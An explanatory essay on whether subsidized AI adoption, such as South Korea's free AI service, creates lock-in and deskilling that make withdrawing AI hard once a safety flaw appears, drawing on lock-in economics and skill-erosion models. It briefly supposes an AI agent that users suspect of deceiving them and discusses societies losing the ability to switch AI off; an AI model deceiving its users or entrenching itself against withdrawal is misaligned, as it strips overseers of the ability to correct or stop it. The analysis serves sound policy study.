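# Subsidized AI adoption and the difficulty of withdrawing it later

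## The claim, and what would count as withdrawal

South Korea will open a free AI service to all residents on December 15, 2026. The service, built by teams led by the telecom companies SK Telecom and KT and the internet company Kakao, combines general-purpose chatbots with agents that connect to government systems, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026).

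Other governments, and the AI companies themselves, also give such services away or sell them at a discount. The worry is that these offers will leave people and institutions so dependent on AI that nobody could withdraw it if it proved dangerous. The argument is that subsidies raise adoption, which then changes people's skills, the number of staff an organization keeps, the software it runs and the politics around it. Those changes make the system harder to give up. By the time a serious safety problem comes to light, they have made it too hard for a government or a company to withdraw the system.

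Each link can fail even if the others hold. People may sign up for the free service and hardly use it, or they may have been about to buy it at full price, in which case the subsidy only made them adopt it sooner. An office may adopt AI and still keep its trained staff and old software. The safety problem may surface in the first months, before much depends on the system. Withdrawal may be expensive, but if the expense is small compared with the threatened harm, a sensible government would still withdraw. High expense may also delay withdrawal without preventing it, though a four-year delay matters a great deal if the harm is severe.

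Dependence, the middle of the chain, can develop without anyone making a bad decision. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of dangers from AI, describes it as the sum of individually rational choices, each of which makes it slightly harder to act without AI the next time. Formal models of skill loss make this idea precise.

### Terms

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks by itself, rather than only answering questions. The Korean agents, for instance, will make reservations and payments for people who ask by messenger, phone call or text message, as Nam reported in *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts* (2026).

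A subsidy is any arrangement that lets users pay less than a service costs, whoever covers the difference. In South Korea, the state covers much of it. Han reported in *Can AI be a public utility?* (2026) that the government is supplying processors this year and plans to cover nationwide operating costs from 2027. A company covers the difference when it sells below cost, for example through a cheap subscription that it hopes to charge more for later. A procurement discount, which is a special price for a public buyer, is also a subsidy if a ministry pays a token fee for something that costs the supplier real money to run. Such a discount often has an end date.

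A switching cost is what a user must spend or lose to change from one product or way of working to another. For an organization that builds software with AI, *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) lists proprietary interfaces, supplier-specific data structures, work processes that staff have adapted to the tool, and skills they have acquired with it. The cost can be more personal for an individual. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) points out that someone who leaves an AI assistant after years of use loses its memory of them and has to teach a new one their preferences from scratch.

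Two hypothetical benefits offices show the difference between path dependence and lock-in. In 2026 one office accepts free AI agents and lets most of its caseworkers go, while its neighbor declines the offer. By 2030 both face the same prices and workload, yet one runs on agents and the other on people. This is path dependence, because the outcome depends on the order of earlier events and not only on present costs and preferences. The office with the agents is also in lock-in if it would do better with caseworkers and ordinary software but stays as it is because rehiring and retraining would cost more than it would gain by switching.

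*Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, defines lock-in more strictly, as a past choice making the alternatives effectively inaccessible. Few technologies would meet that standard, whereas a definition based on the cost of switching allows for degrees of lock-in. A technology can also become locked in without being the best one. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) attributes lock-in more often to coordination between users, sunk costs and organizational routines than to technical superiority, and *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adapts the economist W. Brian Arthur's equation for lock-in to the choice of handing work to AI.

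### Four acts that pass for withdrawal

"Withdrawing" AI can mean ending the subsidy, going back to an earlier version of the model, changing supplier, or doing the work without AI. These differ enormously in difficulty. Suppose the benefits office receives 1,000 applications a day. Its agents read each one, check the applicant's income against tax records, write to ask for missing papers, work out the entitlement and start the payment. A caseworker can decide ten applications a day, so the office once employed 100 of them. It now keeps 20, for appeals and odd cases. (The numbers are illustrative.)

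Ending the subsidy changes only the price, so the office has to pay for agents it used to get for free. If an agent costs $3 per application and a caseworker costs $30, the office will find the money and keep using the agents, and any problems with them will continue.

A version rollback replaces the agents' AI model, the trained program that produces their text and decisions, with an earlier version from the same supplier. It can be quick if the supplier still runs the old version, and it helps if an update introduced the flaw. The office would want to repeat its tests on past cases, and it would have to check the notes its agents keep on half-finished applications. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) sets up an experiment in which one model writes such a memory and another has to read it. The paper notes that rebuilding every memory after a change can be costly and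 that the original evidence may no longer exist. The experiment concerns upgrades, but a rollback creates the same problem in reverse because the older model has to read the newer one's notes.

A supplier switch replaces one company's AI system with another's. The office needs a new contract, new connections to the tax and payment systems, revised instructions for the agents, another round of tests, and some training for its 20 remaining caseworkers. It can prepare for much of this. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which deals with countries that rely on foreign AI, advises organizations to use at least two independent suppliers. It also recommends that they keep a fallback model and store its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) locally. According to the paper, many organizations have already had to do something similar because of volatile business models, competitors' advances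 and withdrawn services.

A return to work without AI means that people and ordinary software do the task again, with no replacement AI model. On the day the agents stop, the 20 caseworkers decide 200 applications and the other 800 join a queue. If hiring and training take six months, or about 125 working days, the queue reaches 100,000. Even with 120 caseworkers, more than it ever employed, the office would decide only 200 more applications a day than it received. Clearing the queue would take another 500 working days, or roughly two years, while people wait for money they need for rent.

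Caseworkers also need working tools. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that designers may leave out human controls, as in a car without a steering wheel or an industrial control system with no operator interface. An office that has let its old case-management software lapse is in a similar position. It may keep the legal authority and physical means to switch its agents off, yet find the decision very hard because it has no workable alternative. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes this situation for organizations in general. The outcome is not inevitable, and the same paper lists independent fallback systems, retained expertise and rehearsed transition procedures as ways to make withdrawal easier. In the example, if the office had kept 60 caseworkers, its queue would grow by 400 a day instead of 800.

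### A flaw that every supplier shares

Which form of withdrawal helps depends on where the flaw is. A rollback fixes a fault in one update, and a change of supplier fixes a fault in one company's models. If all the leading models share the flaw, an office that changes supplier pays the full cost of moving and still has the flaw. Only a return to work without AI removes a shared flaw, so that form of withdrawal is the hard test of the claim.

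Models from different companies share many of their mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random picks among the wrong options. More accurate models had more of their errors in common, even across companies. Having the same maker raised agreement in that set by only about two percentage points. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99 percent of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. An office that switched between those two would have changed very little besides its supplier.

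*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern for forecasts. On 568 yes-or-no questions about future events, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, models from three rival companies, correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. That measure probably overstates the case, since two forecasters who answered "50 percent" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular flaw. The paper's explanations are more useful: overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback, and a common basic architecture. All three could spread a safety flaw as well as a factual mistake. Still, neither study tested for dangerous dispositions in agents, which are very different from wrong answers in a quiz.

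### Where the worry comes from

People worried about this before there were computers. In June 1863, Samuel Butler published a satirical article, "Darwin among the Machines", in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. The article calls for the destruction of every machine, and adds that if people find this impossible, it proves that their servitude has already begun. *Erewhon* (1872), Butler's novel about a country that has destroyed its advanced machines, grew out of the article.

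The best-known modern version appears in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), a Wired magazine essay by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In the central passage, Joy quotes Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose text he had come across in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In Kaczynski's account, people hand decisions to machines because the machines decide better, until they are "so dependent on them that turning them off would amount to suicide". Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and, in his view, criminally insane, but admitted that he saw some merit in the reasoning. That reasoning does not involve a subsidy. If machine decisions are good enough, people come to depend on them even at full price, and a discount at most speeds up the process.

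The current version of the claim is called "AI lock-in". *AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, a position paper by Kim, Lee and colleagues at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), uses the term for excessive reliance on AI that leads to deskilling, the loss of the ability to do a task unaided. Such reliance also weakens people's capacity to function independently and leaves systems vulnerable when AI becomes unavailable or compromised. The paper describes dependence at the individual, societal and national levels, in scenarios that range from one person's fading skills to the failure of a country's infrastructure. The consulting firm Gartner uses the same phrase in *AI's Double-Edged Sword* for skill loss inside companies, and predicts that by 2030 half of enterprises will have permanently lost skills they need in two or more essential jobs.

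This is a broader idea than economic lock-in because its definition includes the loss of skill. Kim, Lee and colleagues emphasize service disruptions and geopolitical conflicts, which take AI away whether or not anyone is ready, whereas a government considering withdrawal for safety reasons may choose to tolerate the danger instead. Both cases depend on how much harm being without AI would cause, so evidence about outages is also relevant to deliberate withdrawal. However, the position paper relies on scenarios, which cannot establish how large that harm is.

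In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, asks what could make governments lose the ability to restrain AI development. He includes society's dependence on AI among the political obstacles. He sorts the obstacles into reversible, difficult to reverse and almost impossible to reverse. The release of a catastrophically dangerous model falls in the last group. Although he wants governments to act soon, he rates dependence as only difficult to reverse.

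### The case that exit stays cheap

Others expect competition and falling prices to keep withdrawal possible. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) divides switching costs into labor, such as converting data between formats and testing connections, and coordination among people, which is hard to automate. AI agents can increasingly do the conversion and testing from start to finish. Lock-in that consisted only of this labor disappears. The benefits office could have its new supplier's agents rebuild the link to the tax records.

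Common standards also help. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates that connecting *N* kinds of agent to *M* tools takes *N* × *M* connectors if each pair needs its own, but *N* + *M* with a shared protocol. For 20 kinds of agent and 50 tools, that means writing 70 pieces of software instead of 1,000. An organization can also reuse the instructions it writes for its agents. *GENESIS* (2026) describes an agent system for mobile-network research whose instructions are in plain language, and expects a move to another company's agent to require new entry points but no rewriting of workflows.

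*Harness Engineering* (2026) examined the source code of eleven coding agents. Three of them, OpenHands, Aider and Mini-SWE-Agent, can use more than 100 models through one common layer, whereas the agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are tightly coupled to their makers' own interfaces. OpenCode supports many suppliers but still contains about 1,400 lines of code to handle their differences. A buyer's initial choice of product therefore determines much of the later cost of switching suppliers, and a free offer may influence that choice.

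All this suggests that the benefits office could afford to switch suppliers, which may be enough if the flaw is in one company's models. It does much less to make a return to work without AI affordable. Competition among AI suppliers does not make caseworkers any cheaper to hire, and if cheap agents lead other offices to let their caseworkers go too, there will be fewer trained people to rehire. Agents could help by writing ordinary rule-based software that calculates entitlements and keeps running without a model after the agents are withdrawn. Whether anyone should rely on that software depends on the flaw, because a model that misreads handwritten letters may well write sound code, which people can test, but one that users suspect of deceiving them is a poor choice to write its own replacement.

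## Lock-in theory: how a temporary subsidy can have a lasting effect

A few years of cheap AI agents could change what people choose afterwards, at full price. Economists have found two reasons why a temporary subsidy can have this kind of lasting effect. One buyer's choice can affect the next buyer's, and buyers may have spent money that they cannot get back. In the textbook account of a market, which leaves out these effects, the buyers who came for the discount leave once the price goes back up.

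### Arthur's model

W. Brian Arthur built the standard model of how one adopter's choice affects the next in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), though economists usually cite the version he published in 1989. He starts with an island where cars arrive all at once and there is no rule about which side of the road to drive on. The drivers have no preference of their own, but each benefits from using the side that most others use. Chance puts one side ahead, and the remaining drivers then choose it too. After that, offering a few drivers a small reward to change sides would achieve nothing.

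The model itself has two technologies, A and B, and two kinds of adopter in equal numbers. One kind naturally prefers A and the other B. They arrive one at a time, in random order, as their old equipment wears out. Each picks whichever technology pays more at that moment and keeps it for good. For an adopter who prefers B, technology A is worth *a*, plus *s* for every earlier adopter of A. Technology B is worth *b*, plus *s* for every earlier adopter of B, and *b* is larger than *a*. This adopter will nevertheless choose A when

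*a* + *s* × (adopters of A) > *b* + *s* × (adopters of B),

which is the same as saying that A's lead over B exceeds (*b* − *a*) / *s*. Beyond that lead both kinds of adopter choose A, so every new arrival adds to the lead and the gap in payoffs keeps growing. The market is then locked in to A. There is a matching threshold on B's side.

The lead wanders up and down like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses until it reaches one of the thresholds, as it eventually will. An observer who knows every payoff, but not the order in which people arrive, can predict that one technology will take the whole market, but not which one. Scott Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, credits Arthur with showing that markets choose the best technology only under certain conditions, where economists had assumed they always did.

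All this depends on payoffs rising with adoption. If they fell, as they do for hydroelectric power once builders have used the best dam sites, people would move back toward the other technology as the first became popular, and an early advantage would disappear. If payoffs stayed flat, a subsidy would change choices only while it lasted.

### A worked example

Let A be work with agents and B work without them, and let the adopters be offices like the benefits office. A reluctant office values agents at 6 and unaided work at 10. Each value rises by 0.2 for every office that has already made the same choice. The reluctant office therefore changes sides when agents lead by more than (10 − 6) / 0.2 = 20 offices. A subsidy of 3 raises the value of agents from 6 to 9 and lowers that threshold to (10 − 9) / 0.2 = 5. (All the numbers are invented.)

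| Lead of agents, in offices | Advantage of agents to a reluctant office, full price | Same, with a subsidy of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −1 |
| 5 | −3 | 0 |
| 12 | −1.6 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 0 | 3 |
| 200 | 36 | 39 |

Suppose the government ends the subsidy when agents lead by 12. Reluctant offices had been choosing agents, but at full price unaided work is again better by 1.6, so the next reluctant offices choose unaided work. If the subsidy ends at any lead above 20, they keep choosing agents and pay full price. Ending the subsidy a few weeks later can be enough to change the outcome. Once the subsidized lead has passed 5, every office that arrives picks agents, so just 15 more offices move the lead from 6 to 21. At 3 each, they cost the government 45.

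The subsidy that ended when agents led by 12 still improves their chance of taking the market, even though reluctant offices have gone back to their old choice. Suppose the keen offices are a mirror image of the reluctant ones, valuing agents at 10 and unaided work at 6. Without any subsidy, and starting level, each way of working has an even chance of taking the market. Starting from a lead of 12, the chance that agents reach +20 before they fall to −20 is (12 + 20) / 40, or 80 percent.

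Reversal is much more expensive. At a lead of 200, agents are worth 36 more than unaided work even to a reluctant office, so only a payment above 36 would persuade it to choose unaided work. Each office that takes the money shortens the lead by one and lowers the next payment needed by 0.2. Getting the lead back down to 20 takes 180 payments totaling about 3,260, assuming every new arrival is reluctant. Keen ones would require larger payments. Arthur concludes that small subsidies to the losing technology do nothing, large ones can drive out the winner, and a government that has a favorite should influence the process at the very start.

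The example is sensitive to the figure of 0.2. If each earlier adopter added only 0.02, reluctant offices would not choose agents until agents led by 200 adopters, or by 50 with the subsidy. A short program would then probably end before lock-in occurred.

### Where AI fits the model badly

In Arthur's model, two new technologies compete to replace an obsolete one, whereas work without agents is already established. If the model started with a thousand offices working without agents and none using them, agents would not spread, with or without a subsidy. *Innovation and Lock-in* (Cantner and Vannuccini, 2016), a review of the later literature, reports the economist Ulrich Witt's objection that real markets are rarely empty at the start and that new technologies displace established ones all the time. Agents can spread even with no initial users because they improve with time and with use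 elsewhere in the world, both of which Arthur left out to keep the mathematics simple.

His adopters also choose once and never reconsider, whereas a real office can cancel its contract. So when the subsidy ends in the worked example, "going back" strictly refers to the next reluctant office's choice, not to an earlier adopter switching back. The model also has no sellers that set prices to win customers, as AI companies do.

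The theory may fit this case least well in assuming that unaided work improves as more offices choose it. People have processed benefit claims by hand for a long time and have already learned most of what there was to learn. Arthur notes that when the gains from learning run out for both technologies, they can share the market. Unaided work seems more likely to get worse as offices leave it. Colleges close the courses that trained caseworkers, the vendor stops updating the old case-management software, and the remaining staff's skills may fade, which adds to the cost of switching back. Cantner and Vannuccini attribute a similar view to Page, that the true cause of path dependence is the damage to the options people did not choose. The arithmetic is the same whether agents gain 0.2 or unaided work loses it. But the distinction matters a lot to a government that wants to keep withdrawal possible,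 because it can pay to keep a training course open without slowing the spread of agents at all.

### Why payoffs might rise with adoption

Learning is the source Arthur stresses. Users discover faults, makers fix them, and later buyers get a better product. He cites supersonic aircraft, which improved rapidly once real designs had flown. The economist Robin Cowan has explained the dominance of one nuclear reactor design in the same way. For AI agents, much of this learning happens at the supplier and reaches every customer in the world, so a single country's subsidy adds little to it. But a country's own program does add working connections to its tax records and people who know how to supervise agents under its benefit rules.

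Adopters also gain from using the same system as everyone else. Klemperer's *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (2005) distinguishes direct from indirect network effects. Direct effects occur when each user gains from others using the system, as with telephones. Indirect effects occur when more users attract more complementary products, as a popular computer attracts software. An office with agents might get quicker answers from a bank that also has them. As more offices adopt agents, software firms would design case-management systems on the assumption that an agent does the typing.

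Network effects can also reach people who don't adopt a technology. Cowan and Gunby studied farmers who could either spray pesticide or rely on predatory insects to eat the pests. In a survey of path dependence, the economic historian Puffert summarizes their finding that spray drifts over from neighboring fields and kills the useful insects, so a farmer often cannot do without chemicals unless the whole neighborhood does. An office without agents would face a similar problem if applicants used agents to write longer and more frequent appeals.

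Expectations can contribute to lock-in before any of these gains arrive. If people think agents will become standard, colleges and software firms prepare for that, which helps make it happen. Arthur thought such expectations could settle the outcome "even if founded on very little". A government that announces free agents for the whole population is predicting that agents will become standard and also funding their adoption.

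The difficulty of withdrawing agents depends a good deal on why the payoffs rise with adoption. Suppose 250 of 300 offices use agents and 50 do not. A reluctant office with agents gets 6 + 0.2 × 250 = 56. If it gives them up alone, it gets 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 20, a loss of 36. Now suppose a ban moves all 300 offices at once. If the gains come from the number of offices currently working the same way, unaided work is now worth 10 + 0.2 × 300 = 70, and the office is better off than before. It had kept its agents only because it could not count on the others to switch too, and the ban solves that problem. If the gains come from accumulated experience, the ban does not supply the trained caseworkers that unaided work lacks, and every reluctant office at first takes the full loss of 36.

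### Cheap at first, expensive later

Sellers have their own reasons to subsidize. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey of the economics of switching costs, explains them using a two-period model with two identical firms that cannot commit to future prices. Suppose it costs either firm 10 a year to run an office's agents, and changing supplier costs the office 4. In the second year, the existing supplier can charge just under 14, because switching to a rival that charges 10 would cost the office 14 in total. Both firms expect this, so they bid the first-year price down to 6. In general, the early price is the firm's cost minus the customer's switching cost, and the later price is the firm's cost plus the switching cost.

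Over the two years the office pays 20, which is what the service cost to provide. In this simplest case the low opening price does the customer no harm, even one who never thought about the second year. Farrell and Klemperer doubt that things usually work out so well. When the amount people buy depends on the price, they buy too much in the cheap period and too little in the expensive one. The cheap period matters more for dependence on AI, because at a price of 6 an office will hand agents tasks worth less than 10 to it and reorganize its staff accordingly.

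Public buyers seem to stay with their existing supplier. Farrell and Klemperer cite Greenstein's study of US federal agencies that bought mainframe computers in the 1970s. He found that the agencies tended to return to the same vendor, even after he controlled for other reasons they might have had to do so.

This model, however, covers only the cost of changing supplier. If common standards reduced that cost to zero, the early discount and the later markup would both disappear and agents would cost 10 every year, but the office would be no closer to working without them. The model fits a state subsidy even less well. The government has no second period in which to earn its money back, so it may keep paying, especially if users defend the subsidy politically.

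### Sunk costs and the single office

A temporary subsidy can have a lasting effect even if offices' choices don't affect one another. In *Investment and Hysteresis*, Dixit (1992) asks why firms don't invest as soon as a project looks profitable but wait until prices are well above long-run average cost, and why they then stay in business for long periods while losing money. He explains both habits by comparing investments with financial options. When a decision is expensive to undo and the future is uncertain, waiting has value.

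Sunk costs alone can make the threshold for adopting a technology different from the threshold for abandoning it. Suppose installing agents costs the benefits office $1 million, returning to caseworkers would cost $2 million, and the office pays 10 percent interest. Leaving uncertainty aside, it should install agents only if they save more than $100,000 a year, the interest on the installation cost. Once it has them, it should go back only if they cost over $200,000 a year more than caseworkers would. Between those two thresholds, the office keeps whichever it already has.

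Now suppose agents would save the office $50,000 a year. The office declines to install them until a government grant pays for the installation. Some years later the supplier raises its price, and agents cost $150,000 a year more than caseworkers. The office keeps them, although no office would install them on those terms. Economists call this hysteresis, because the grant's effect persists long after the grant has ended.

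Uncertainty widens the gap. An office has good reason to delay spending $2 million that it cannot recover until it sees whether prices come down again. It also has reason to wait if it suspects a safety flaw but next month's tests might show that the agents are safe. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, a theoretical paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, finds that the gap tends to widen as sunk costs rise, and that well-entrenched firms are more likely to leave when shocks are more persistent. This suggests that offices will be slower to give up agents over a flaw they expect the supplier to patch than over one they believe is permanent. Waiting for a patch is sensible unless the supplier keeps promising one without delivering it.

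### The objection: owners and foresight

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think economists have greatly exaggerated the importance of lock-in. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, their 1995 paper, separates three claims that often go under the same name. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, as when someone parts their hair on the left for life. In second-degree path dependence, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known that when they made it. In third-degree path dependence, people could have avoided the mistake or could still correct it, because they knew of a better path that was feasible even after counting the cost of switching to it. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that only the third kind is a market failure, and they found no convincing case of market activity sustaining one.

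Their argument relies on a second example from Arthur, in which everyone has the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 to the first adopter and gains 1 for every ten earlier adoptions. Technology B starts at 4 but gains 3 for every ten. With more than 30 adoptions each, B would be worth more than A, but nobody adopts B because each new adopter compares A's current payoff with B's starting value of 4 and picks A.

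Liebowitz and Margolis ask what adopters know. If the payoffs depend on how many people eventually join, and everyone can see the table and expects a large market, they will all choose B at once. If the payoffs depend only on earlier adopters, anyone who can see the table would rather wait than go first, and a modeler has to explain why anyone adopts at all. If nobody knows what B could become, choosing A is just bad luck. Choosing A is an avoidable mistake only if someone knows that B is better and fails to profit from that knowledge.

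With 100 adopters, the table's payoffs total 1,450 for A and 1,750 for B. (Liebowitz and Margolis give 2,090 for B, which does not match the table, but their argument depends only on B's total being larger.) The owner of B can therefore afford to pay early adopters to join, outbid the owner of A, and earn the money back from later adopters.

By this argument, subsidizing AI could be beneficial. The owner of a better technology can sell it below cost to overcome a bad start, and a company that gives its agents away may be doing the same. If agents are better for most offices in the long run, the subsidy has kept those offices from staying with a worse technology.

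But here the correction can only favor agents, because companies own them and can invest in their spread. Nobody owns unaided work, so no firm can pay offices to keep their caseworkers today and profit from it in ten years. Klemperer notes that competition tends to favor a proprietary technology over an open one without a sponsor, as with Microsoft's products and Linux, because a single owner has reason to market its technology strategically. Caseworkers with ordinary software are an extreme case of a technology without a sponsor. If anyone pays to keep that option available, it will probably have to be the state, which in South Korea is paying for the agents.

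### Keyboards, video recorders and coal wagons

Liebowitz and Margolis also attack the historical evidence, most successfully in the best-known cases. The QWERTY keyboard dates from 1873, when Christopher Sholes arranged the keys to stop an early typewriter from jamming. According to the economic historian Paul David, it won because the first teachers of touch-typing happened to teach it. Offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave new typists a reason to learn it. The layout remained after the jamming problem was solved, even when August Dvorak offered a rival keyboard in the 1930s. David repeated a claim that retraining typists on Dvorak's layout paid for itself within ten days.

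That claim has not held up. Liebowitz and Margolis traced it to dubious experiments and cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 percent at most. The design expert Donald Norman puts it nearer 10 percent. Puffert, who reports both figures, accepts that retraining would not be worth the cost, so staying with QWERTY is not an avoidable mistake. He also points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's account of the typing schools, which explains how history determined the outcome.

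Farrell and Klemperer infer the value of compatibility from even a small disadvantage of QWERTY. New typists choose QWERTY even though they have no other layout to unlearn. If they spend a fifth of their working time typing, and QWERTY is 5 percent slower than the alternative, using the same keyboard as everyone else must be worth at least 1 percent of their earnings. Yet most people type on their own or their employer's machine, where compatibility should hardly matter. If such a seemingly weak network effect can keep a standard in place for over a century, the network effects around AI agents could be stronger than they look.

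The video recorder is a better case for the critics. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS reached the United States in the summer of 1977 and was outselling Betamax within months. By 1984 every manufacturer but Sony had switched to VHS. Liebowitz and Margolis show that picture quality was about equal and that VHS tapes ran longer, enough for a film or a football game. Buyers preferred the longer tapes, and Betamax lost despite Sony's head start. Puffert agrees that they refuted the popular claim that the worse format won, though he cites other research in which dealers and manufacturers backed VHS partly because they saw others backing it.

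Lock-in can persist even when the loss is much larger than a few percent, as it did with Britain's coal wagons. The railways used small, badly braked wagons until the middle of the twentieth century, although the historian Scott, whose work Puffert summarizes, estimated that modern ones would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent. The old wagons stayed in use because of how the law divided costs and rights between the railways and the collieries. The collieries owned many of the wagons, and regulation obliged the railways to carry them or pay compensation. A railway would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. The change came soon after the state nationalized both industries.

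### Harm that nobody foresaw, or that falls on others

A serious flaw discovered after adoption is a case of what Liebowitz and Margolis call second-degree path dependence. The offices made a reasonable choice given what they knew, and Liebowitz and Margolis regard later regret as naive. That is a fair judgment of the original decision, but it has no bearing on whether the offices can now stop using the agents. The remedies they rely on also fail here, because nobody can steer a market away from a flaw that nobody knows about. Even an owner with perfect foresight about costs and demand would still have subsidized the agents.

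Once the flaw is known, their test becomes whether leaving is worth the cost, including the cost of organizing it. If it is not, they call staying efficient. Puffert finds this test useful for judging government policy but much less useful for understanding how people got stuck. The test can also define lock-in away, because the more expensive it is to leave, the more efficient staying appears.

Suppose next that the agents' mistakes cost applicants, who did not choose the agents, 50 per office. At a lead of 200, each reluctant office gains 36 by keeping the agents. Everyone together would be better off by 14 for each office that stopped using them, but no office has a reason to stop. Liebowitz and Margolis would count the applicants' losses, since they define efficiency by total social benefit. They expect people who know they would gain from a change to pay for it. Here, thousands of applicants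 would have to pool their money to pay an office more than 36, and many of them have no idea why their claim failed. The owner of the agents, whose foresight was supposed to help, earns more if nothing changes. A ban, liability for the damage, or a tax above 36 would work, but each requires a government that is prepared to act.

A government that counts all the harm can still withdraw the agents if it accepts a loss of 36. Farrell and Klemperer write that lock-in "is seldom absolute". The government should withdraw the agents if they are certain to do damage of 50. If there is a one in ten chance of damage of 200, the expected harm is only 20, and it would keep them until the evidence pushed that chance above 18 percent. If the possible damage is 10,000, a chance of 0.4 percent is enough to justify withdrawal. So lock-in should do most to prevent withdrawal where the harm is moderate or the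 evidence weak. Clear evidence of a catastrophic flaw would easily justify the loss, but the danger is that this evidence comes late.

Much of the later research treats lock-in as temporary. Cantner and Vannuccini collect models in which users escape lock-in when something new appears, more easily if an organization can assemble a critical mass of them. In the pesticide case, new pests and growing resistance sometimes ended reliance on the established method. AI users would most obviously switch to a newer AI system, which may have the same flaw.

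Variety among users is more promising. Cantner and Vannuccini report Bassanini and Dosi's result that two technologies can keep sharing a market, even when payoffs rise without limit, if adopters differ enough. Some offices would then never adopt agents, however many others did, and would still have experienced caseworkers and working software when the others needed them.

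## Models in which using AI erodes the skill to work without it

In Arthur's model, an office that values unaided work at 10 still values it at 10 no matter how long other offices have used agents. But people who stop doing a task usually get worse at it, so returning to unaided work becomes less valuable the longer they go without doing it. Several recent models are built around this loss of skill.

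*A Simple Model for AI-Induced De-skilling* (Chowdhury, Ding and Nwankwo, 2025) describes a person who has AI only some of the time and must otherwise do a task alone. In the model, this person should use AI whenever possible for some tasks and never for others, depending on how often the task comes up, how quickly the skill fades and how often AI is available.

In *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026), low competence makes a person rely on a tool, and relying on some tools lowers competence further. This makes the system bistable, meaning that the same person with the same tool can settle at either high skill or heavy dependence, depending on their history. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) finds the same two outcomes for a single learner, and that more capable AI widens the range of starting points that end in low skill.

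### People who copy their better-paid peers

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a whole population rather than one person. Each member works either with or without AI. The payoff from working without AI equals the person's skill, a number between 0 and 1. The payoff from working with AI is *b*, which is the same for experts and novices.

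In the paper's model, skill rises toward 1 with practice and falls toward 0 with reliance on AI. At the default rate of 0.2 per time unit, an expert who switches to AI drops to 0.37 after five time units, while someone with no skill who starts practicing reaches 0.63 in the same period.

About once per time unit, each person looks at a randomly chosen peer. If the peer works the other way, the person copies them with probability

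1/2 + 0.4 × (peer's payoff − own payoff).

An AI user earning 0.6 who meets an expert earning 1 therefore switches to working without AI with probability 0.66. The user switches after seeing the expert's payoff, but will earn only what their own remaining skill yields, which could be 0.1.

### Why the way back is harder

Suppose everyone is an expert earning 1, and one person tries AI and earns *b*. AI use spreads if *b* is above 1. If *b* is below 1, this person is more likely to give up AI than the others are to adopt it, so AI use dies out. Skill erosion doesn't affect this threshold because nobody has lost any skill yet.

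Now suppose everyone has relied on AI for so long that no skill remains, and one person stops using it. This "holdout" earns almost nothing at first, improves with practice, and may give up at any moment. Anyone who copies the holdout also starts with no skill. The population returns to unaided work only if each holdout converts, on average, more than one AI user before giving up. Because conversion and giving up both depend on the gap between the holdout's skill and *b*, this condition is met when the holdout's skill, averaged over the time spent without AI, exceeds *b*.

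A rough calculation puts the threshold at about 0.29. If payoffs hardly influenced copying, a holdout among AI users would switch to AI at a rate of 0.5 per time unit, and so last two units on average. With relearning at 0.2, average skill over that time is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or 0.29. Lambiotte's exact figure at the default values is 0.32, slightly higher because payoffs do influence copying, so the least skilled holdouts tend to switch first. In simulations with 10,000 unskilled AI users and 20 holdouts, the holdouts' chance of bringing the population back to working without AI disappeared between *b* = 0.30 and *b* = 0.34.

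For any *b* between 0.32 and 1, then, both experts and people dependent on AI stay as they are. At *b* = 0.6, an expert earns two-thirds more than an AI user, yet a population that has lost its skill does not regain it. Without erosion, both thresholds would be 1.

The speed of relearning sets the lower threshold, since it determines how much skill a holdout regains before giving up. Doubling that speed raises the threshold from 0.32 to 0.49. If the whole population has already lost the skill, the speed of erosion has no effect on the threshold, because a holdout starts from zero however long the skill took to disappear. In a mixed population, faster erosion makes it easier to tip into dependence. At *b* = 0.6, the tipping point is 71 percent adoption if skill erodes at 0.1 per time unit, 59 percent at 0.2 and 48 percent at 0.4.

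### A subsidy that ends

Lambiotte also simulates a temporary rise in *b*, which could represent a period of low prices. A population made up only of experts would have no AI users to copy, so in these simulations people choose a way of working at random in 2 percent of their decisions. These random choices narrow the bistable range to between 0.48 and 0.82.

The population starts with few AI users and a benefit *b* of 0.6. The benefit then jumps to 1.2 for a set time and returns to 0.6. Lambiotte ran 20 simulations of 10,000 people for each duration of the boost. After a boost of 15 time units, adoption fell back in every run. After 16 units it stayed high in 30 percent of the runs, and after 17 it stayed high in all of them. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, 17 units is about four months.

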